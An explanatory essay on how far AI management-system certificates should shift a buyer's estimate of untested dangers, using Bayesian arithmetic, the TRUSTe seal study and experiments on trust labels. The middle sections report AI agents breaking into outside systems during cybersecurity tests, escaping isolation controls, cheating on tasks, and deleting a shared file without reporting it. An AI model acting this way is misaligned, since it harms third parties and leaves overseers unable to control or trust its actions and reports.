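To separate conformity from strength of practice, Surve and colleagues invented a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and wrote audit records for it. They judged whether each record conformed to the standard, then rated whether the practice was mature enough for the risk, meaning consistently carried out, monitored, improved and connected to the relevant parts of the vehicle. Of the records, 89.9% conformed, but only 34.3% of those reached the high-assurance category. That share ranged from 22.4%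 to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. Because the company is invented, these figures don't estimate how real companies perform, but they do show how an organisation can conform almost everywhere and still have many practices that are too weak for the risks they address. Surve and colleagues also point out that even a record with the highest rating would not be a technical test.

It is unclear how often vendors and auditors raise the less obvious dangers unprompted. Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 only began in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* describes the evidence on adoption as thin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for the most capable models. An auditor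 who works from the vendor's own list of risks will miss whatever that list omits. The paper also places ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI, built for particular tasks, and that standards bodies largely developed before general-purpose systems arrived.

A vendor that disagrees with the mark can easily improve it by showing the buyer the entry in its risk assessment, the test it ran and the result. The buyer can then rely on those documents, and the certificate gives her some reason to believe the vendor keeps them in order.

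The office manager's sheet would have had four rows: hostile instructions in email, messages sent to the wrong person, wrong changes to tenants' records, and access to more data than the job needs. She would have marked each row "general duty" and left the column for the vendor's tests empty. She could then have asked the vendor to fill in that column and, in the meantime, let the agent draft replies but not send them.

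## How much a certificate should change an estimate of untested danger

Even with "general duty" in every row of the office manager's sheet, the certificate may still provide some weak evidence about dangers that its criteria never mention. A vendor that pays for an audit and passes it may be more careful in general than one that never applied, and a careful vendor is more likely to have protected its agent against hostile email.

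A certificate could also be evidence that a developer is less safe. Vendors with weak products may want a certificate more than vendors with strong ones, because they have less other evidence to show customers. Whether a certificate should raise or lower an estimate of danger, and by how much, depends on what share of safe developers hold certificates and what share of unsafe ones do. Nobody has measured those shares for AI, but simple arithmetic shows how much they would matter.

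### Bayes' rule with 100 developers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing the certificate = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of safe developers that hold the certificate, divided by the share of unsafe developers that hold it. "Safe" means safe from one particular danger, such as hostile instructions in email.

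Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is safe. Her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 50% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones hold the certificate, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. Her odds rise to 1.875, which is a probability of about 65%. The same result comes from counting 100 developers. Of the 60 safe ones, 30 hold the certificate, and of the 40 unsafe ones, 16 do, so 30 of the 46 certified developers, or about 65%, are safe.

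The table repeats the calculation for different shares of safe developers. The last column shows how much false assurance a reader has if the certificate raises their estimate from 60% to 80%. All the shares are invented.

| Safe developers with a certificate | Unsafe developers with a certificate | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief that the system is safe | False assurance at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
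| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 65% | 15 points |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 60% | 20 points |
| 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 53% | 27 points |

An 80% belief that a certified developer is safe would be too high even if every safe developer held the certificate. All 60 safe developers would then have one, along with 16 unsafe ones, and 60 out of 76 is 79%. This maximum falls as more unsafe developers hold the certificate. If half of the unsafe developers hold it, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every safe developer holds it too.

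The same formula applies to the office manager's earlier figures. She began with a 20% chance that the agent would send tenants' data to the wrong person, and lowered it to 5% because of the certificate. That would be right only if safe vendors held the certificate nearly five times as often as unsafe ones. The careful reading, which lowered her estimate to 18%, requires a ratio of about 1.14. To get below her 10% limit for granting full access, she would need a ratio above 2.25, which is impossible if more than 44% of unsafe vendors are certified.

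The same arithmetic applies to a vendor with no certificate. If 50% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones hold certificates, the estimated probability that an uncertified developer is safe should fall from 60% to about 56%. A buyer who rejects a small vendor just because it has no certificate is probably overreacting.

A buyer can easily count the same evidence twice. Three certificates with a ratio of 1.25 each would raise a 60% belief to about 75%, but only if each one added new evidence. One well-run compliance department can earn all three, so the second and third may add almost nothing. A certificate also adds little if the buyer's starting estimate already accounts for the vendor's large size, security team and published test results. The relevant shares are therefore those among developers that otherwise look alike to her.

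Certified developers may be safer because careful ones apply, or because preparing for the audit makes them more careful. A buyer can ignore the difference, but a regulator has to consider it. If the regulator makes the certificate compulsory, every developer on the market will hold one, so the likelihood ratio will be 1 and the certificate will no longer help anyone choose between them. The requirement might still make developers safer on average.

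### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Likelihood ratios below 1 have occurred in practice. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the privacy seals that TRUSTe sold to websites, which displayed them to reassure visitors. Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest participants are the most eager to join a market, as when bad drivers buy more insurance.

Edelman analysed about half a million websites, the most visited ones according to a large American internet provider. He took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. Its software entered a separate email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware, and it checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. TRUSTe's rules did not forbid spyware in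 downloads or limit how much email a site could send, so the study is a fair test of what a privacy seal is worth as evidence about dangers the certifier did not test.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Edelman's counts give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, well below the 0.75 in the table's last row. The seal should therefore have made visitors more wary, but only slightly, because most sites were trustworthy with or without it. Someone who knew that 97.5% of popular sites were trustworthy should have lowered their estimate for a particular site to 94.6% on seeing the seal.

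The result held in several checks. Popular or commercial sites might differ for reasons unrelated to the seal, so Edelman controlled for traffic and type of web address. He also repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, since a more complex site can fail an automated test in more ways. The seal's coefficient fell to about half its original size but remained statistically significant, so complexity may explain part of the gap but probably not all.

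TRUSTe objected that Edelman had not explained his assumptions and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It added that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe erred towards trusting them. The point about privacy is correct, so the study doesn't show whether members kept TRUSTe's privacy rules. But visitors who took the seal as a sign of a decent site also cared about spam and spyware. An overly strict SiteAdvisor would have marked down sites without the seal too, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference.

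### How untrustworthy sites came to hold more seals

Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices, and it charged them up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a fee if it turned a site away. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. An untrustworthy site could therefore get the same seal as an honest one, and arguably had more to gain from it.

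Visitors should eventually have learned to ignore such a seal, and sites would then have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly and keep trusting a seal because the first sites to hold it were trustworthy. The membership figures fit this account. TRUSTe had 28 members in January 1998, none of them untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. (The 5.4% figure covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend depends on his assumption that sites didn't change much.

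A competing seal from BBBOnLine did better. Its applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. Edelman concludes that stricter checks gave the seal some positive value. This is plausible, but three sites are too few to establish it, and the difference was not statistically significant. His estimate for complex sites is negative, although his text says the result holds for them. The stricter scheme was also slow, issuing only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

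### Would AI certificates attract the wrong developers?

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to get than a TRUSTe seal was, because a vendor with no real procedures would have trouble passing the audits. In this respect it is closer to BBBOnLine's seal. But as with TRUSTe, the applicant pays the certifier, a weakness that accreditation is partly meant to limit.

AI developers also know less about their products than website operators know about their sites. An operator whose site sends visitors hundreds of emails a week knows this and can seek a seal to look trustworthy anyway. A developer that has never tested its agent with hostile email doesn't know whether the agent would obey the instructions in it, so it can't be seeking a certificate to hide the answer. Adverse selection would therefore be weaker for dangers that developers haven't tested for.

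The ratio can also fall below 1 without any bad faith. Companies that sell the most capable models to large businesses have the strongest commercial reason to get certified, and the most capable models are also the best at breaking into networks. A small firm with a modest model may have neither the certificate nor the dangerous capability. Across all developers, certificates could therefore be associated with greater danger. A buyer who already knows that she is getting one of the most capable models should ignore this association and compare its developer only with developers of similarly capable models, much as Edelman compared complex sites only with each other.

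For AI, then, the ratio could be a little above or below 1, so the buyer can try a value on each side. Ratios of 0.75 and 1.25, for example, would move a belief of 60% to about 53% and 65%. The two ratios are a judgment rather than a measurement. If the buyer would make the same decision at both percentages, she can ignore the certificate. Otherwise, she needs evidence about the danger itself.

### Unauthorised access by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

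Anthropic and OpenAI both list ISO/IEC 42001 among their certificates, and in July 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach nine days earlier, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a fictional target. They ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup of an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

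On September 9, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' conduct. In September, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

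Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the models got around the controls isolating them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI names the agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks as a primary cause and calls the incident a "warning shot".

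### Did the certificates cover this work?

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a year before the earliest of its four incidents. Anthropic names testing as part of the certified system, so tests of unreleased models may be in scope, but only the certificate itself could show whether they are.

OpenAI publishes more detail about its security audits. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its ISO 27001 certificate covers only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after the company disclosed its part in the breach, lists ten products and the audits covering each, but no research or testing systems. The latest SOC 2 report covers the year to June 30, 2026, which ended days before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The auditors could therefore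 have been right about everything they examined.

Whether OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered this work is less clear. The certificate covers consumer and business products and models, and an internal research model is not obviously one of them, though agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the incident. OpenAI's security page gives no date for the certificate, so the page does not show that the company held it in July.

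### What two disclosures can prove

Anthropic's case alone shows that a developer's certification does not guarantee that its models won't break into other people's systems.

The two incidents don't help estimate the likelihood ratio, however. In the example with 100 developers, every row of the table includes the same 16 unsafe developers with certificates, so finding two of them is unsurprising whether the ratio is 1.25, 1 or 0.75. The rows differ only in how many *safe* developers hold a certificate, which the incidents don't show. To estimate the ratio, someone would have to do what Edelman did and check a large number of developers, with and without certificates, against the same measure of danger.

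Counting disclosures would be a poor substitute because it would penalise the developers that search hardest. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. When it published its July post, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose and could be mistaken for a safe one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point in an alert about AI agents, saying that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern.

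### One company, several models

A ratio calculated for companies would still hide differences between a single company's models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results for individual models. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

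Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Any certificate for Google's management system would be the same for all three, so it could not help a buyer choose between them. These rates matter beyond office tasks because cheating played a part in the Hugging Face breach.

Cheating rates seem to depend partly on the developer. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%. These low rates shouldn't be credited to the companies' certificates, because the same two companies also had the incidents of 2026, and a comparison of a few developers can't separate the effect of an audit from everything else they do.

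The rates also depend heavily on the task. The UK AI Security Institute counted how often models took prohibited or out-of-scope actions in its cybersecurity tests, and every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These figures don't contradict Gray Swan's, because they cover different models from the ones at the top of its ranking. But a model that cheats in 0.8% of ordinary tasks may cheat at a different rate in a buyer's own office.

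Gray Swan's tracker also covers dangers that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses only through a general duty. For example, it measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates show how well the safeguards work, not how much the models know about such weapons.

Before using any of these figures, the office manager would have to ask which model her vendor's agent runs on and whether the vendor will tell her when that model changes.

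## Whether certification labels raise trust in AI

By the calculations so far, a certificate should usually change a buyer's estimate of an untested danger by only a few percentage points. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much certificates change people's views of AI in practice. Nearly all their experiments use certification labels. Participants see a seal, often with a paragraph explaining it, and then rate their trust in an AI system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. These ratings can show whether a label changes trust at all, but nobody can convert them into percentage points of false assurance like the office manager's 13.

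In some experiments, a certification label raised trust in AI a great deal, but in another, a seal from one of Germany's best-known certifiers had no measurable effect.

### Signalling theory and the trust tipping point

Researchers who expect labels to raise trust usually start from signalling theory in economics. It holds that a good seller can prove its quality by doing something a bad seller would find too difficult or expensive, such as passing a demanding audit. The buyer doesn't have to understand the audit as long as she believes that a careless seller would probably have failed it or never applied. She is assuming that careful sellers are more likely than careless ones to have the label (a likelihood ratio above 1). That assumption was false for TRUSTe's privacy seals.

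Signalling theory explains why a buyer might reasonably respond to a good label, but people may respond to a bad one too. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) draw on persuasion research to distinguish between thinking through what a label says, which takes effort, and treating it as a quick cue that somebody has checked the system. Someone who relies on the cue will react to a cheap seal in much the same way as to an expensive one.

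Older experiments with seals on shopping websites gave mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which seals had no effect on trust, and a 2016 study in which a seal raised trust and eased shoppers' concerns. In 2020, Adam and colleagues suggested that a "trust tipping point" could explain both results. A seal would raise trust in a website that people find somewhat doubtful, but not in one that already seems trustworthy enough.

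### Experiments in which a label raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people who had heard of AI but didn't work with it, then surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving a loan). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it.

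The survey then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real label from a Swiss foundation. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Participants rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had the label. In the high-stakes cases, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the AI from 53 to 61. In the low-stakes cases, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. The changes varied widely from person to person. For high-stakes trust, their standard deviation was 18 points, twice the average change.

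The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison group that gave a second rating without seeing the label, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the label itself. Between the two ratings, the survey also asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision. The 71% who said yes may then have felt obliged to give a higher rating a few minutes later. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, though Scharowski and colleagues state that it had no part in the design or analysis.

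In the interviews, people liked the idea that experts had checked something they couldn't check themselves, and they wanted the auditors to have no financial ties to the company. But only 2 of the 12 interviewees said that the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, compared with 11 for security. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could produce "blind trust". In the larger survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed the risks they associated with AI, and 21% said it did not.

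In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments that randomly assigned people to see a label or not, which avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey. All the AI systems were fictional. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. They then rated their cognitive trust (the belief that the system is competent) and affective trust (the belief that it means well) on scales from 1 to 7. One statement about affective trust was "MyJob cares about my well-being". Participants also rated their intention to use such systems.

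The researchers recruited 128 participants for the first experiment through social media and direct messages. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use by 1.10.

The second experiment had 232 participants, recruited in the same way. It compared no label with the plain label from the first experiment and with a longer one that also listed seven principles from the European Commission's expert group on AI, including privacy, transparency and accountability. The plain label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and intention to use by 2.21, while the longer one raised them by 2.63 and 2.46. In a direct comparison, the longer label produced about half a point more cognitive trust and 0.4 points more affective trust than the plain label.

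These are very large effects for a small picture and a paragraph of text. The effect on cognitive trust also more than doubled from the first experiment to the second, although both used the same plain label, fictional system and recruitment method, and nothing in the designs explains the increase. The two experiments are decent evidence that the label had some effect, but neither is a good guide to its size.

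The third experiment is better. It had 846 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with quotas to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half of them judged systems for important decisions (MyJob, and one that screens university applicants), and half judged systems that recommend music and television series. For the first system they saw, the averages were:

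| Rating, from 1 to 7 | With the label | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Affective trust | 4.69 | 3.75 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |

The midpoint of these scales, 4, means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. People leaned slightly against using the system without the label and were neutral with it. Trust clearly rose, but the average participant was still far from wanting to use the system. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music, whereas in the Swiss survey it was somewhat larger when more was at stake.

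### How people rate a system without a label

The third experiment also differed from the first two in that each unlabelled system came with a sentence saying it had not received a certification label. De Almeida and colleagues added this so that all participants would know such labels existed. Part of the gap between labelled and unlabelled systems could therefore be a penalty for being described as uncertified rather than a bonus for being certified. Real vendors without a certificate normally don't mention that they lack one.

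After rating the first system, all participants rated a second one that had no label. People who had seen a label on the first system gave the second an average of 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower. Affective trust was slightly lower too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One vendor's label can therefore slightly lower trust in a competitor. Some drop may be fair, as with the uncertified developers in the earlier arithmetic, but we can't tell from a trust scale whether 0.3 points is the right size.

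People seem to assume that an AI product is about average in trustworthiness when nobody points out that it lacks a label. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking participants pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. The products had either no label or a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Every participant saw all four versions, mixed together, and rated trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

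Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer reports the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. For trust it was about 10 to the power of 232. This shows clearly that participants responded to the colours, but it doesn't measure how large the response was. Such strong evidence is also to be expected when people look at sixteen invented products and know nothing about each one's trustworthiness except the colour of a light.

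Ratings of unlabelled products matched those of products with a yellow light on all three measures. Before any label, average trust was about 2.5 out of 5, a little below the midpoint, so people weren't enthusiastic, but they didn't treat missing information as a bad sign either. Pfeuffer sees this as a bias that leaves people open to both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, and argues for compulsory labels with several levels.

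The word "bias" may be too strong, since an average rating is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about a product. But the finding matters for ordinary ethics certificates, which a product either has or lacks. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a product without such a label may have failed an audit or never been audited. If people give unlabeled products an average rating, a company that fails an audit and doesn't disclose it loses very little.

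In an earlier experiment with 102 people, reported in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer used the same traffic light to represent only the security and privacy of a product's data. In the later experiment, the light stood for all seven of the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust followed the colours in both experiments. Pfeuffer tentatively suggests that such labels may have an effect whatever their exact criteria are. The comparison is loose because the participants and pictures differed, but it fits the idea that many people use a label as a quick cue.

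Pfeuffer found that participants who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted green products more, and red ones less, than other participants did. The same was true of participants who trusted AI more in general. This may be partly because low trust ratings can't fall much further, but the results give no sign that knowing more about AI makes people less influenced by labels.

### Experiments with little or no effect

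Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, tested trust seals for AI systems in a preregistered online study. The seals generally did not affect trust, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verify the AI system, although they understood this kind least.

Tausch and colleagues went further and asked people to hand over money, if only in their imagination. Their preregistered experiment had 520 participants from Prolific's German pool. Each imagined inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. There were four advisers, and each person met one of them:

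- a robo-adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality
- the same FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars
- FinBot with a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified for every possible input
- a certified human adviser

The certificate didn't raise trust in FinBot. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the plain version, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. Ratings of how dependable it seemed were almost identical, between 4.41 and 4.45 out of 7. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but would very probably have detected a rise like the one in the large British experiment. A 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect on trust, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 0.3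 points to a rise of about 0.1.

The results for money were similar. People entrusted an average of €51,673 to the plain FinBot and €54,454 to the certified one, and the median was €50,000 for both. The difference between the averages could easily be due to chance. But the sums varied so much from person to person that the certificate's effect on the average could be anywhere from a decrease of about €5,000 to an increase of about €10,000. Tausch and colleagues note that the verified FinBot had a median of €65,000, and wonder whether assurance might influence behaviour without people noticing. That is possible, but the comparison wasn't statistically significant, and it concerns mathematical proof rather than certification.

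Participants were clearly paying attention, because other information changed their trust a lot. At the end, half learned that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the text also attributed the result to the market. These returns affected trust far more than an audit or a proof did.

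A company can also call its AI trustworthy without any certificate. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested the effect of that word on 478 people. Half read a definition of "trustworthy AI" and half read a definition of "reliable AI", both attributed to experts. All participants then judged three scenarios in which AI helped a driver with trip planning, parking or steering.

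The choice of word didn't affect people's general trust in the system, their intention to use it, how confident they would be driving with it, or how much they would blame it or hold it accountable. Two of the eight questions about accepting the technology showed a difference. People who had read "trustworthy" were more inclined to agree that automotive AI cares about our well-being and that learning to use it would be easy. The second result is only just significant, and with eight questions one such result could easily be luck. The first is firmer, but the definition of trustworthy AI had told participants that it should care about ethical norms, so some may have been repeating what they had read.

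The experiment had no control group that read neither word, so it couldn't have detected an increase in trust that was the same for both. It is evidence against a special effect of the word "trustworthy", but it provides little evidence about labels.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the main comparisons on a common scale by dividing each change in trust by the standard deviation of people's ratings. For the Swiss survey this gives a lower figure than the 0.5 in the original paper, which divided by the standard deviation of the changes instead.

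| Experiment | Participants | System | Change in trust with a label | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Various, low and high stakes | 7 to 9 points out of 100 | About 0.3 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Job applications | 0.8 to 1.0 on a 7-point scale | About 0.7 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second, plain label | 232 | Job applications | 1.5 to 2.1 on a 7-point scale | About 1.4 |
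| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Job applications or music | 0.8 to 0.9 on a 7-point scale | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Tausch and colleagues, certified FinBot | 520 | Investment advice | −0.1 on a 5-point scale | About −0.1 |

The last two rows come from large randomized experiments. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between their results, so some difference in their designs must have contributed to it.

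Who issues a label may affect whether it raises trust. People who rely on a label trust an institution because they can't judge the product themselves, so the label should fail when they don't trust the institution. The result from Wischnewski and colleagues supports this, though people who trust certifiers may be more trusting in other ways too. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award such labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company.

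But familiarity with the issuer can't explain the gap in the table. TÜV is well known in Germany, yet its certificate didn't raise trust in FinBot. The label in the British experiment came from an unnamed "foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness", which no participant could have heard of.

The text that participants read about the label is a better explanation. The British participants read that a label means a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", and that a panel of experts had checked this. They then had to say whether the system was trustworthy, so anyone who believed the text had more or less been given the answer. The Swiss and the traffic-light experiments also explained their labels as signs of trustworthiness. FinBot's certificate came with a more modest description. It said that an external body had tested the AI and that the AI met the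 necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly".

That warning may well have cancelled out the effect of the certificate, but the experiment can't confirm this because no group saw the TÜV certificate without the warning. If it did, similar warnings could help keep people from reading too much into a label. Other explanations are possible. People might be more sceptical when money is involved than when the AI handles a job application, or they might care more about a bank's name than about any seal on its software. Tausch and colleagues suspect that participants may not have noticed the information or considered it important.

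The tipping point fits the Swiss survey but not the table's last two rows. In the Swiss survey, willingness to use AI for hiring rose from 36 to 64, while for price comparison it rose only from 75 to 80. However, high ratings also have less room to rise, which would produce the same pattern without any tipping point. In the last two rows, trust in the plain FinBot and cognitive trust in the unlabelled British systems both started 54% of the way up their scales, but only one of them changed.

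Differences between the samples explain some of the differences in effect size. The largest effect comes from the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, whose participants were mostly young, well educated and living in Germany. The experiment recruited them through social media and direct messages, and people recruited this way may know the researchers or guess what they hope to find. In a sample closer to the general public, the effect was half as large in standard deviations. The British participants and FinBot's both came from Prolific, so the recruitment source can't explain why only one group responded.

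A harder problem is that nearly all of these figures record what people say rather than what they do. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred AI with a label, and Tausch and colleagues cite American research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. Yet when Tausch's team varied the certificate and asked people how much imaginary money they would invest, the certificate made no clear difference to the amount. People who reported more trust in their adviser did invest more, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts. So a label that raised trust would probably affect behaviour, but less than the trust ratings suggest.

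Participants also saw an invented product for only a minute or two, with no reviews, price or colleague's recommendation, and no chance to try it. A label will tend to look powerful when people have so little else to judge by. FinBot's investment results show how easily other information can outweigh a label, so the effect is probably strongest before a buyer has any experience of the product, which is when the office manager decided how much access to give her vendor's agent.

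A certification label probably raises people's stated trust in an unfamiliar AI system, at least when it comes with a statement that independent experts found the system trustworthy. The British experiment deserves the most weight because of its size and sample, and it points to a rise of about three quarters of a standard deviation over a system that people know is uncertified. The rise could be smaller over a system whose maker says nothing about certification. If the label comes with a more cautious explanation, or from an issuer that people don't trust, the rise may be close to zero.

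None of these experiments shows that the added trust was mistaken. The labelled systems were fictional, so they had no actual level of safety to compare with participants' trust, and a participant who believed that experts had vetted MyJob had good reason to trust it more. The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought the experts had examined, beyond general trustworthiness, or whether they now felt safer about a specific risk such as a cyberattack.

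## Whether trust spreads to dangers nobody tested

When a certification label raises trust in an AI system, the extra trust may be limited to what the label covers. A buyer who sees a privacy certificate may only become more confident that the system protects personal data, as intended. But if she also becomes more confident that the agent will ignore instructions in a hostile email, the certificate has given her false assurance.

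Psychologists call one form of this spread the halo effect, the tendency to infer unrelated good qualities from one known good quality. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 as an error people make when they rate one another.

Some spread of trust is reasonable, though, because a vendor that passes an audit may be more careful in general. A halo effect doesn't require any opinion about the vendor. The agent seems safe to the office manager because she likes that it is fair.

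An inference about the vendor and a halo effect would lead someone to give the same answer on a questionnaire, so researchers need other ways to tell them apart. The inference should fade once she has direct information about the danger, such as a test result, because she was relying on the vendor's character only in place of that information. A halo effect should be stronger in people who care more about the certified quality. The inference shouldn't vary in this way, because if a certificate is evidence of a careful vendor, it is equally good evidence for a privacy campaigner and for someone who never thinks about privacy.

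### Organic cookies and fair-trade chocolate

The closest experiments are about food. "Organic" and "fair trade" describe how a company produces or buys its ingredients, not how many calories the food contains.

Schuldt and Schwarz (2010), in *The “organic” path to obesity?*, showed 114 students the nutrition label for Oreo cookies. Of these students, 72 read that the cookies were "made with organic flour and sugar". Both labels listed 160 calories for two cookies, and the instructions drew attention to the number. The students then rated the cookies' calories compared with other brands, from 1 (fewer) to 7 (more). The organic cookies averaged 3.94 and the ordinary ones 5.17, a difference of almost one standard deviation. Students also thought people could eat the organic cookies more often.

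This looks like a halo effect. The students could see the calorie count, so they didn't need to guess it from the producer's character. But they had to guess the calories in other brands, and Schuldt and Schwarz suspect they assumed ordinary cookies had more than 160. The label also had more influence on students with strong environmental views. For students two standard deviations above average on a scale of these views, the estimated ratings were 3.40 for organic cookies and 5.53 for ordinary ones. For those two standard deviations below average, the ratings did not clearly differ. The evidence that environmental views mattered is borderline (p = 0.05).

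In a second experiment, about relaxing a precaution, 214 students read about Susie, who wants to lose weight and is thinking of skipping her usual three-mile run. They rated skipping it as more acceptable if she had just chosen an organic dessert (5.42 out of 7) than an ordinary one (4.99). The effect was much smaller, at 0.27 standard deviations, and again borderline. The average was 5.37 when Susie had eaten no dessert, so the word "organic" roughly cancelled out the dessert's effect. A buyer who skips a security test because the vendor has an ethics certificate would be making a similar mistake. But environmental views made no difference this time, and Schuldt and Schwarz mention another possible cause, moral licensing, in which people feel entitled to a lapse after a good deed.

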